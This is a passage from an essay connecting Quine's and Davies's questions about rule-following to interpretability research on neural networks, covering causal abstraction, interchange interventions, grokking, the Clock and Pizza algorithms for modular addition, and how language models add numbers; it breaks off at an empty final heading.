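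Patterns of loss can also mislead. The essay describes Davies's case of a speaker who stores the hundred meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two types of nutrient keep going. When a nutrient fails to arrive, she loses a whole group of sentences, just as if she had lost the axiom for a word, though she has no such axiom. Davies explained that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. If she found out that "a" names Peter and not John, the supply would not change the meanings stored for the ten sentences containing "a".

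The essay asks why nobody could invent a similar story about revision. For example, a device might correct the other nine cells whenever the speaker corrects one. This would probably not be a counterexample, because a mechanism that carries a correction from one sentence about John to all the others does what the axiom for his name was supposed to do.

### From speakers to language models

Davies applied his account to neural networks in 1990 and concluded that typical ones did not satisfy it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding argues that current language models can. Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might handle all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one internal mechanism. Davies called such a mechanism a *causal common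 factor* and required a system to have one wherever its inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning.

Researchers can change a network's internals directly instead of waiting for an injury. If the network has a common factor for the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change the answer to every question about where the tower stands, but not the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network memorised its sentences, changing one internal pathway should affect only one sentence. Budding presents this as a reply to Quine. It appeals to dispositions, as Quine asked, but these dispositions concern changes inside the system.

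Davies also required that inputs that belong together share a physical property that triggers the common factor, and this was the requirement he thought networks failed. In a network, the pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single pattern that all inputs about coffee share. Budding thinks it is enough if related inputs produce patterns that lie close together. But closeness doesn't guarantee that the same mechanism processes them, so the case for a shared mechanism has to rest on interventions.

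Her evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and others published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activations and restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought back the right answer. They then changed weights in a middle layer so that the model linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model also gave the new location for paraphrases of the original sentence, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

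Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts. A 2023 study by Peter Hase and others found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. This weakens the case considerably. A successful edit shows that later layers will use the information it adds, but not that the old answer came from the same place.

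Even a clear common factor would show only that certain inputs go through the same mechanism. An algorithm also has an order of steps and intermediate results, and a test for it has to account for both.

### One swap, worked through

*Causal abstraction* is a relation between a network and an algorithm that holds when changes to the network's internal states have the effects that the algorithm predicts. A standard example uses the *hierarchical equality task*. The input consists of four items, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the right answer is "yes" if $a = b$ and $c = d$ are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise.

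Psychologists use versions of this task because it calls for a relation between relations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees can do it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that carried over to new objects, but later experiments showed that they can. An obvious algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

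$$B_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad B_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. A network could also get the right answers another way, such as by storing a table.

An *interchange intervention* tests this by running the algorithm on one input, the *base*, while giving a variable the value it has on another input, the *source*. For example, the base 3, 3, 5, 8 gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, and the source 2, 7, 4, 4 gives $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$. The answer is "no" for both inputs. If $B_1$ is given its source value during the run on the base, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes "yes". This change can't come from copying the source's answer, because that answer is also "no".

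The next step is to do the same to a network. Suppose that a small invented network solves the task and that all the information about the two pairs passes through a layer with two units:

| First pair | Second pair | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | −0.2 | 1.4 | yes |
| same | different | 0.6 | 0.8 | no |
| different | same | −0.8 | 0.6 | no |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | yes |

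The later layers compute $1.4h_1 + 0.2h_2$ from the two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answer "yes" if the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither unit corresponds to $B_1$ or $B_2$, since both units change when either pair changes. But two weighted sums of the units recover the variables exactly:

$$B_1 = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 \qquad B_2 = -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$$

These sums form an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Geometrically, the map rotates the axes used to measure the activations.

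On the base input, the units have the values (0.6, 0.8), which the map rotates to (1, 0). On the source input, they have the values (−0.8, 0.6), which the map rotates to (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (0, 0), and rotating back gives activations of (0, 0). The later layers then compute 0 and output "yes", as the algorithm predicted.

Someone who supposed instead that unit 1 by itself was $B_1$ would copy −0.8 into the base and leave unit 2 at 0.8. The later layers would compute −0.96 and answer "no", contrary to the prediction. One failure could be bad luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

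$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{swaps tried}}$$

This example has four kinds of base and four kinds of source, making sixteen combinations. With the rotation, the network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen. If we treat either unit alone as $B_1$, they agree on eight, which is no better than guessing.

### The general definition, and how to find the map

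Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each one that gives its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules, in the simplest case by holding a variable at a fixed value. Let $N_i$ be the network after intervention $i$, let $\tau$ be the alignment map, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm $A$. The requirement is that

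$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. On the left, one changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the change and runs the algorithm. If the two always agree, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the requirement includes having the same outputs.

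In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units in the network. Geiger and colleagues report that a 2024 experiment found no such groups in a network trained on hierarchical equality. Training tends to spread information over many overlapping units, as in the example above. But the experimenters found the two comparisons after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer.

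Nobody can guess such a rotation in a layer with hundreds of units. *Distributed alignment search* learns it. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates, say $k$, should stand for the variable. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations on input $x$, let $R$ be a rotation, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The swapped activations are then

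$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P\,R\,h(\text{source}) + (I - P)\,R\,h(\text{base})\big)$$

where $I$ leaves every coordinate as it is. At the start, $R$ is usually random. The program makes a swap, lets the network finish its calculation from $h'$, and compares the output with the one that the algorithm predicts for the same swap. It then adjusts $R$ slightly to reduce the difference and repeats this with many pairs of inputs. This is ordinary training, except that the network's own weights stay fixed and only the rotation changes.

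The search looks for a rotation under which the algorithm's predictions are correct, so success on the pairs used in the search is weak evidence for it. The relevant measure is accuracy on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues also worry that a variable may appear only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, a concern that grows as search methods become more powerful.

### What the swaps add to a list of outputs

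If each of the four items is a digit, the task has 10,000 possible inputs, and the network's input-output dispositions consist of one fact for each input. These inputs can also be paired as base and source in 100 million ways. For each pair, there is a fact about what the network would do if a given internal state took its value from the source while the rest of the layer kept its values from the base. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, these facts are as determinate as the outputs.

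Swaps can distinguish systems that give the same output for every input. One example is a circuit, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues describe, that computes the answer from the four items in a single step. It agrees with the algorithm with two comparisons on all 10,000 inputs. The circuit also has a state that records whether $a = b$, but nothing in the circuit reads this state. For 3, 3, 5, 8 the circuit answers "no". Copying the state from 2, 7, 4, 4 into it leaves the answer at "no", whereas the same swap in the algorithm would change the answer to "yes".

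This is a good but incomplete answer to Quine. It explains what it means to say that one of two equivalent rules guides a system, even if the system can't state the rule. It also improves on Evans, who had to rely on what speakers happen to learn or lose. But sometimes several different algorithms pass the test.

Geiger and colleagues go further and claim that this is what it means to implement an algorithm. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's states in new variables, as the rotation did, and then group those variables so that the algorithm is an abstraction of the result. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which redescriptions we permit, for example only linear ones. The definition also relates two abstract objects, so we have to describe a brain or a chip as a causal model before we can apply it.

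Their argument starts from the view that to explain something causally is to be able to say how it would have differed if other things had been different. If an algorithm satisfies the definition, we can use it to answer every question of this kind that it raises about the system, and to work out how to change one variable without disturbing the rest. For a single system with a precisely specified behaviour, they find it hard to see what more one could ask for. Their proposal also makes precise an older idea, defended by David Chalmers among others, that a physical system computes something when its causal structure mirrors the structure of the computation.

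The circuit with the unread state tests this, because it does implement the two comparisons if we allow a broad enough range of redescriptions. Let $B_1$ be the unread state, and let $B_2$ be whether that state agrees with the circuit's answer. These definitions give the right values on every input. On the base input, the state is 1 and the answer is "no", so $B_2$ is 0. But to change $B_1$ to 0 while keeping $B_2$ at 0, the experimenter has to change the answer to "yes" herself. The swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts because she has written that answer into the circuit.

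Geiger and colleagues grant that many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm. They attribute this to a sense of what makes a good explanation, and they keep their broad notion of implementation. Their position is consistent, but it leaves much of Quine's question open. He wanted to know what makes one rule, and not its equivalent, the one that guides behaviour, and a notion of implementation that applies to this circuit doesn't mark that difference. A search confined to rotations would never try this redescription, because whether two states agree is not a weighted sum of them. Telling the systems apart therefore depends partly on which maps are permitted, and if there is no restriction on them, a theorem from 2025 threatens to make the definition trivial.

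Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training. For example, a child who uses the two-step algorithm to compare shapes with shapes and faces with faces should also be able to compare arrows, if she can tell up from down. They cite an experiment in which internal variables, located with linear maps, helped predict how a language model would handle unfamiliar variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Successful prediction is a reason to prefer some maps over others, though which ones depends on what one wants to predict.

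By the strict definition, a network that fits an algorithm on every input except one implements a variant with the exception built in, not the algorithm itself. So looking inside the network that adds numbers of up to 20 digits and fails at 21 does not automatically establish that the failures are mistakes. Geiger and colleagues allow for approximate abstraction, and suggest that the simpler algorithm may sometimes explain more than the exact one.

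### States that the network never enters by itself

A swap may give a network activations it would never otherwise have, so one could object that the result shows how the network behaves when someone tampers with it, not how it normally works.

Part of this objection applies to any experiment on causes. In the algorithm itself, no input has $a = b$ and $B_1 = 0$, so the swap with 3, 3, 5, 8 creates an impossible combination there too. Creating this combination separates the effect of $B_1$ from the effects of the items. Similarly, someone who warms a thermostat's sensor with her hand in a cold room creates an unusual situation. If the heating goes off, she learns that it responds to the sensor and not directly to the room's temperature.

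Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions use only values that the variables have for actual inputs. An experimenter who sets activations directly can use any number. The reply succeeds completely in the worked example, because the swap produces activations of (0, 0), which also occur for any input with two mismatched pairs. But copying unit 1 alone produces (−0.8, 0.8), which doesn't occur for any input.

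A swap can give a direction a value it takes on ordinary inputs and still put the layer in a state that no input produces. Suppose that one unit in a layer is 1 when $a = b$ and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. A second unit is 0 on every input, but later layers would respond if it changed. Now suppose we swap the value along the direction halfway between the two units, from a source input where the first unit is 1 into a base input where it is 0. The swap sets both units to 0.5, and the later layers respond to the second. If the answer changes as a result, the network will seem to use the comparison stored in the first unit, even though no later layer reads that unit. Distributed alignment search could settle on such a direction, since it looks for swaps that produce the predicted output.

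So the objection does not defeat the method, but each result needs a check. A researcher can compare the activations after a swap with those that ordinary inputs produce. In the two-unit case, she would notice at once that ordinary inputs never set the second unit to 0.5. An unfamiliar combination is much harder to spot in a layer with thousands of units, where the remaining layers and positions still carry traces of the original input.

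## What circuits show in small networks that add

Experiments on internal states are most informative when researchers understand a network's task completely and can try every input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as the hours do after 12. The sum of 68 and 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113. The network's only possible inputs are the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of these numbers, so researchers can check them all and leave no untested case where a sceptic could suppose an exception. After training, the network answers nearly every pair correctly, but the question remains which steps it uses.

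### Adding by turning

The network starts by giving each number its own list of 128 values. Nanda and colleagues found that these lists place the numbers on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ lies at the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa) \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Adding 1 to a number moves its point $k/113$ of a turn around the circle. Adding 113 moves the point $k$ full turns, back to where it started, so 125 and 12 share a point and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

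To add, the network combines the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ as two identities from school trigonometry prescribe:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The last layer then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine is never larger than 1, and among the numbers from 0 to 112, only the right answer makes this one reach 1.

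Take 68 + 57 on the circle with $k = 14$. Leaving out complete turns, 68 lies at 152.9 degrees and 57 at 22.3 degrees. The identities give

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.8904)(0.9252) - (0.4552)(0.3795) \approx -0.997$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (0.4552)(0.9252) + (-0.8904)(0.3795) \approx 0.083$$

These are the cosine and sine of 175.2 degrees, which is where 12 lies on this circle, so 12 scores 1. But 4 and 20 lie only 3.2 degrees away and score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from five circles. On some of the others, 20 is a long way from 12:

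| Frequency $k$ | Score of 12 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table counts the five circles equally, which is only roughly true of the network.

### How well the description fits

Any pattern over the 113 numbers is a mixture of waves with 56 possible frequencies. Only six of these frequencies appeared strongly in the lists of values for the numbers, and later parts of the network used five. The middle layer's 512 units affected the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Multiples of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million scores (113 for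 each pair).

These are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the units with the formulas the description assigns them, the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by 3 per cent, and accuracy didn't change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. When they deleted everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they kept only the activity outside the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same score.

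The fall in loss shows that the cleaned-up network is better at addition than the real one, but this is limited evidence that the description fits the network. A good description of addition could lower the loss even if it described the network poorly. The variance that the five cosines leave unexplained is also part of the network's behavior. The damage from the other deletions is stronger evidence, since a stored table of answers would not need these five waves. It is hard to doubt that the network depends on the circles, but there is some room for disagreement about the step that combines $a$ and $b$.

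### The quus-like stage

The training program used only 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and went through them 40,000 times. The network soon got all of these right but most of the remaining pairs wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*.

For thousands of rounds, then, the network computed a quus-like function. Unlike Kripke's invented example, this function arose without anyone designing it, and its exceptions were scattered over the whole domain. It doesn't raise Kripke's puzzle, because testing the network on the other pairs shows that the function isn't addition. But someone who looked only at the training pairs couldn't have distinguished the network at round 2,000 from the network at round 20,000.

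Measurements inside the network can separate the two stages. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network saved throughout training, removed the five frequencies from their scores, and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 rounds this loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, so the network was learning its training pairs without the five frequencies. From then until round 9,400 this loss rose, while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the other pairs. The network still answered the training pairs correctly, but it increasingly relied on the circles to do so. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped between then and about round 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute the jump to *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly in each round, so that those that do little to reduce the loss shrink towards zero. They think it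 removed what the network had memorised. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar rule.

The internal measurement changed thousands of rounds before test accuracy did. But it uses the five frequencies of the finished network, which no one knew at round 5,000. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Another measure, of how few waves the weights contain, doesn't need the five frequencies, but it rose sharply only in the last stage. Someone who already suspected the algorithm could have deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn to see which ones mattered, but Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. The network's dependence on the circles was a determinate fact at round 5,000, even though the tests available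 then might not have identified it.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. In simpler networks without attention, each unit responds to $a$ and $b$ in waves, and the starting point of its output wave is the sum of the starting points of its two input waves. This relation largely survives even when so many training answers are wrong that the network never learns to add. The researchers extracted these starting points from networks with an accuracy of 0.40 per cent and built idealised networks around them, which reached 95.8 per cent. Part of that accuracy must come from the idealised waves, though, which the researchers supplied. The original networks contain useful material for adding, but it would be odd to call addition their rule when they get 99.6 per cent of sums wrong.

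Researchers also disagree about what happens during the jump. Barez and colleagues report an explanation by Vikrant Varma and others, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to add loses the ability when training continues on too few examples. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found that in its small transformers, a circuit already spread through the network changed how it coded the numbers. It found no exchange of one module for another. If the same is true of the network that adds modulo 113, we can't neatly divide it at round 5,000 into a part that memorises and a part that adds.

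### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that learn modular addition always learn the same algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the *Clock*, and found another that they called the *Pizza*.

The Pizza algorithm also puts the two numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint of the straight line between them. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies on the same line extended through the centre towards 9, and 7 + 11 is also 6 on a clock. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on this line, and pairs that add up to 7 have theirs on a line at a slight angle to it, so the network can work out the sum from which line the midpoint is on. It has to treat both ends of the line alike,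 which takes only an absolute value, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

This weakness shows in the scores. The Pizza algorithm gives an answer $c$ the score

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle.

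Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally, so it could not multiply.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the scores' response to small changes in $a$ and in $b$ | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence of the right answer's score from $a - b$ (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
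| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The network with fixed attention behaved as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With only one circle left, it got 32.8 per cent of pairs right and failed completely at particular differences between $a$ and $b$. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores on one circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, though some seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

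The two networks give the same answer to every pair, but much of this evidence comes from their scores. They have the same extension only if we count the highest-scoring answer as the output, rather than the full list of scores. Anyone who can read the scores can therefore detect much of the difference between the networks without examining their internals.

Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had lists of values that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. In the others the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but most of the networks in Zhong's study did not form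 clean circles.

### Did the clock ever exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and concluded that both use the same algorithm. They looked at what the units of the middle layer receive before their non-linear step. In both networks a unit receives approximately a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. For waves that start at the same angle $\varphi$, trigonometry gives

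$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi) = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)$$

The right-hand side already contains the factor that marks the Pizza algorithm. For a given frequency, over 99 per cent of the variance in the units' inputs lay in two dimensions, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern across hundreds of trained networks and argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

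One may wonder how units that only add waves can produce $\cos(w(a+b))$, which seems to need multiplication. The answer lies in the non-linear step that follows. It is easiest to see with units that square what they receive, the case that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use for their theory. Squaring the sum of waves gives

$$2\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(1 + \cos(w(a+b) + 2\varphi)\big)$$

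This contains the angle of $a+b$, but also an unwanted 1 and a shift of $2\varphi$. In networks trained to add modulo 23, He and colleagues found that a unit's outgoing weights follow a wave shifted by $2\varphi$, and that the angles $\varphi$ of units with the same frequency are spread evenly round the circle. When the network adds up these units, the unwanted parts cancel and what remains is proportional to

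$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Pizza score with a square in place of the absolute value.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, ordinary attention does not do the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues thought the Clock depended on. That would correct an intermediate step in an algorithm that researchers had regarded as fully reverse-engineered. The table shows that the right answer's score still depends on $a - b$ much more in one of the two networks than in the other, which is possible even if their activations have the same shape at each stage. I think the claim about the middle layer is well supported, but whether there is only one algorithm depends partly on how finely one describes it.

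### Two accounts of the same networks

The disagreement is sharper for networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and doing one permutation after another gives a permutation too. There are 120 permutations and 14,400 pairs, so every pair can be checked here too. Permutations and the numbers modulo 113 are both *groups*, sets whose elements combine according to a few general laws.

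Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the circle algorithm to all finite groups. They argue that the network turns each permutation into a matrix (a table of numbers that moves points in space, as a rotation does) and multiplies the matrices. They found that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but which matrices each network used was arbitrary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the units sort permutations into classes. One unit, for example, takes one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from each permutation, and the two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts item 5 in first place. The 25 facts of this kind, one for each item and place, together identify the result. Stander and colleagues tested their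 proposal with causal experiments, but they warn that it is very hard to be confident of such conclusions, even in a setting this simple.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier accounts missed part of the structure. The network learns a finite set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and the matrices in the first account only rearrange these points. The same computation can therefore be described as rotations, by following the matrices, or as permutations sorted into classes, by following the points.

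Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation: researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove, without running every input, that it gets at least a certain share right. They turned their explanation into a program that computes such a guarantee from the weights. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds but is weak. For permutations of five items, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the combined account captures something the others left out. However, more than half of the networks got no such guarantee, and the guarantee concerns the network's answers, so a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

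### When two networks count as using the same rule

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that all the variants of modular addition that neural networks learn implement a single abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and of 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results.

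Since 113 is prime, it doesn't split up like this, but the circles do something similar. On the circle with frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 12 are 4 and 20, then 109 and 28, in steps of 8. A unit tuned to this circle responds to the whole neighbourhood, so it only narrows the answer down to a set of numbers. Other circles give different sets, and the right answer is the number they all share. McCracken and colleagues call these neighbourhoods *approximate cosets*. The classes of permutations that Stander and colleagues found are exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore conjecture that networks use the same scheme for every group, though they did not test the groups in between.

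They trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They could usually replace the units with simple wave formulas and keep full accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements agreed. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings for the input numbers, which uses all the available frequencies for reasons they don't know.

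McCracken and colleagues use breadth-first search to explain how one algorithm can have different versions. The search visits all the neighbours of a starting point in a graph, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Two programs can do this but store the list of points to visit differently. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on whether its description includes the storage. Similarly, two networks that use the Clock or the Pizza with different frequencies have more in common than two networks that only give the same answers, but less than two copies of the same weights. He et al. showed that the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate in each unit, so networks trained on the same data can differ in their frequencies by chance.

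A broad description is useful only if it excludes something. The one that McCracken and colleagues propose excludes both a stored table of answers and the schoolbook method with a carry. It also predicts that deleting every circle except the one with frequency 14 should make a network of this kind confuse 12 with 4 and 20, whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza. Only the finer description predicts that a Pizza network with one circle will fail when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, while a Clock network won't. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, so having two of them does not make its algorithm indeterminate. Two descriptions conflict only when they predict different results for the same intervention, and then at most one of them can be right.

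Work from 2026 partly supports the idea of a common scheme. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking, waves and the same trigonometric identities in a model that takes pictures of numbers and produces a picture of the answer. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that, as activations for different answers separate during training, two measures of their arrangement move in opposite directions in transformers and in networks without attention. This suggests different routes to the same behaviour, although networks that train differently can still end up computing the answer in similar steps.

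Networks can even share their steps while computing different functions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113 did so by adding exponents round a circle. The numbers other than zero can be written as powers of a fixed number, so multiplying them means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Earlier researchers had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition, and had found all the frequencies present in such networks and no clear algorithm. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remained. The main difference from the network that adds is which number lies at which point on the circle.

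## Language models that add by several methods at once

The networks in the previous section learned only modular arithmetic. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, so it could easily end up with a patchwork of methods. Researchers have looked inside several models that add small numbers well, and they disagree about whether what they found is an algorithm.

### Many small rules

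Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models calculate by a general algorithm or recall memorised sums, and concluded that they do neither. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so each number in a sum, such as 226, is one token, and so is the answer. The model got 97 per cent of sums right when neither number was above 300.

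The researchers found the parts that matter by making interchange interventions on one component at a time and measuring how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. A few parts of the attention layers copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The ordinary layers from the sixteenth onwards then turn them into an answer, and in each of these layers only about 200 units matter much for a given operation.

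Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raise the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a certain remainder when divided, when it has certain digits, or when the two numbers are equal. For 226 − 68, every unit whose pattern applies raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

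An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern. The standard was fairly loose, since a unit counted as a match even if almost two fifths of its strongest responses fell outside the pattern. Removal experiments give better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the units with one pattern, accuracy on the problems that pattern covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

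The study also reports that the selected components account for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it solved. That figure shows where the calculation happens, but not that the heuristics describe it correctly. On average, more units applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it solved, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because too few heuristics applied. However, these units pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer.

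### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that they do use an algorithm. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

They described the activations for a number $a$ with nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four circles,

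$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The circle with $T = 10$ repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit, while $a$ itself gives the size. A single circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that word for the whole arrangement.

To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activations at its first number with those the formula gives for another number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.21. Copying in the other number's real activations raised it by up to 8.34, while using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. The formula therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses from the first number when it adds.

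In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, attention carries the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores. They propose that the combining step is the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines it. This gap matters because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no network that used the Clock even in the much simpler case of modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of the most important one per cent of GPT-J's units with fitted waves and held the rest at their averages. The model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs to those units, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

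Representing numbers on circles may protect the model against imprecision. A straight line fits GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 almost perfectly, but adding along that line gives the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent right.

### How far the two accounts conflict

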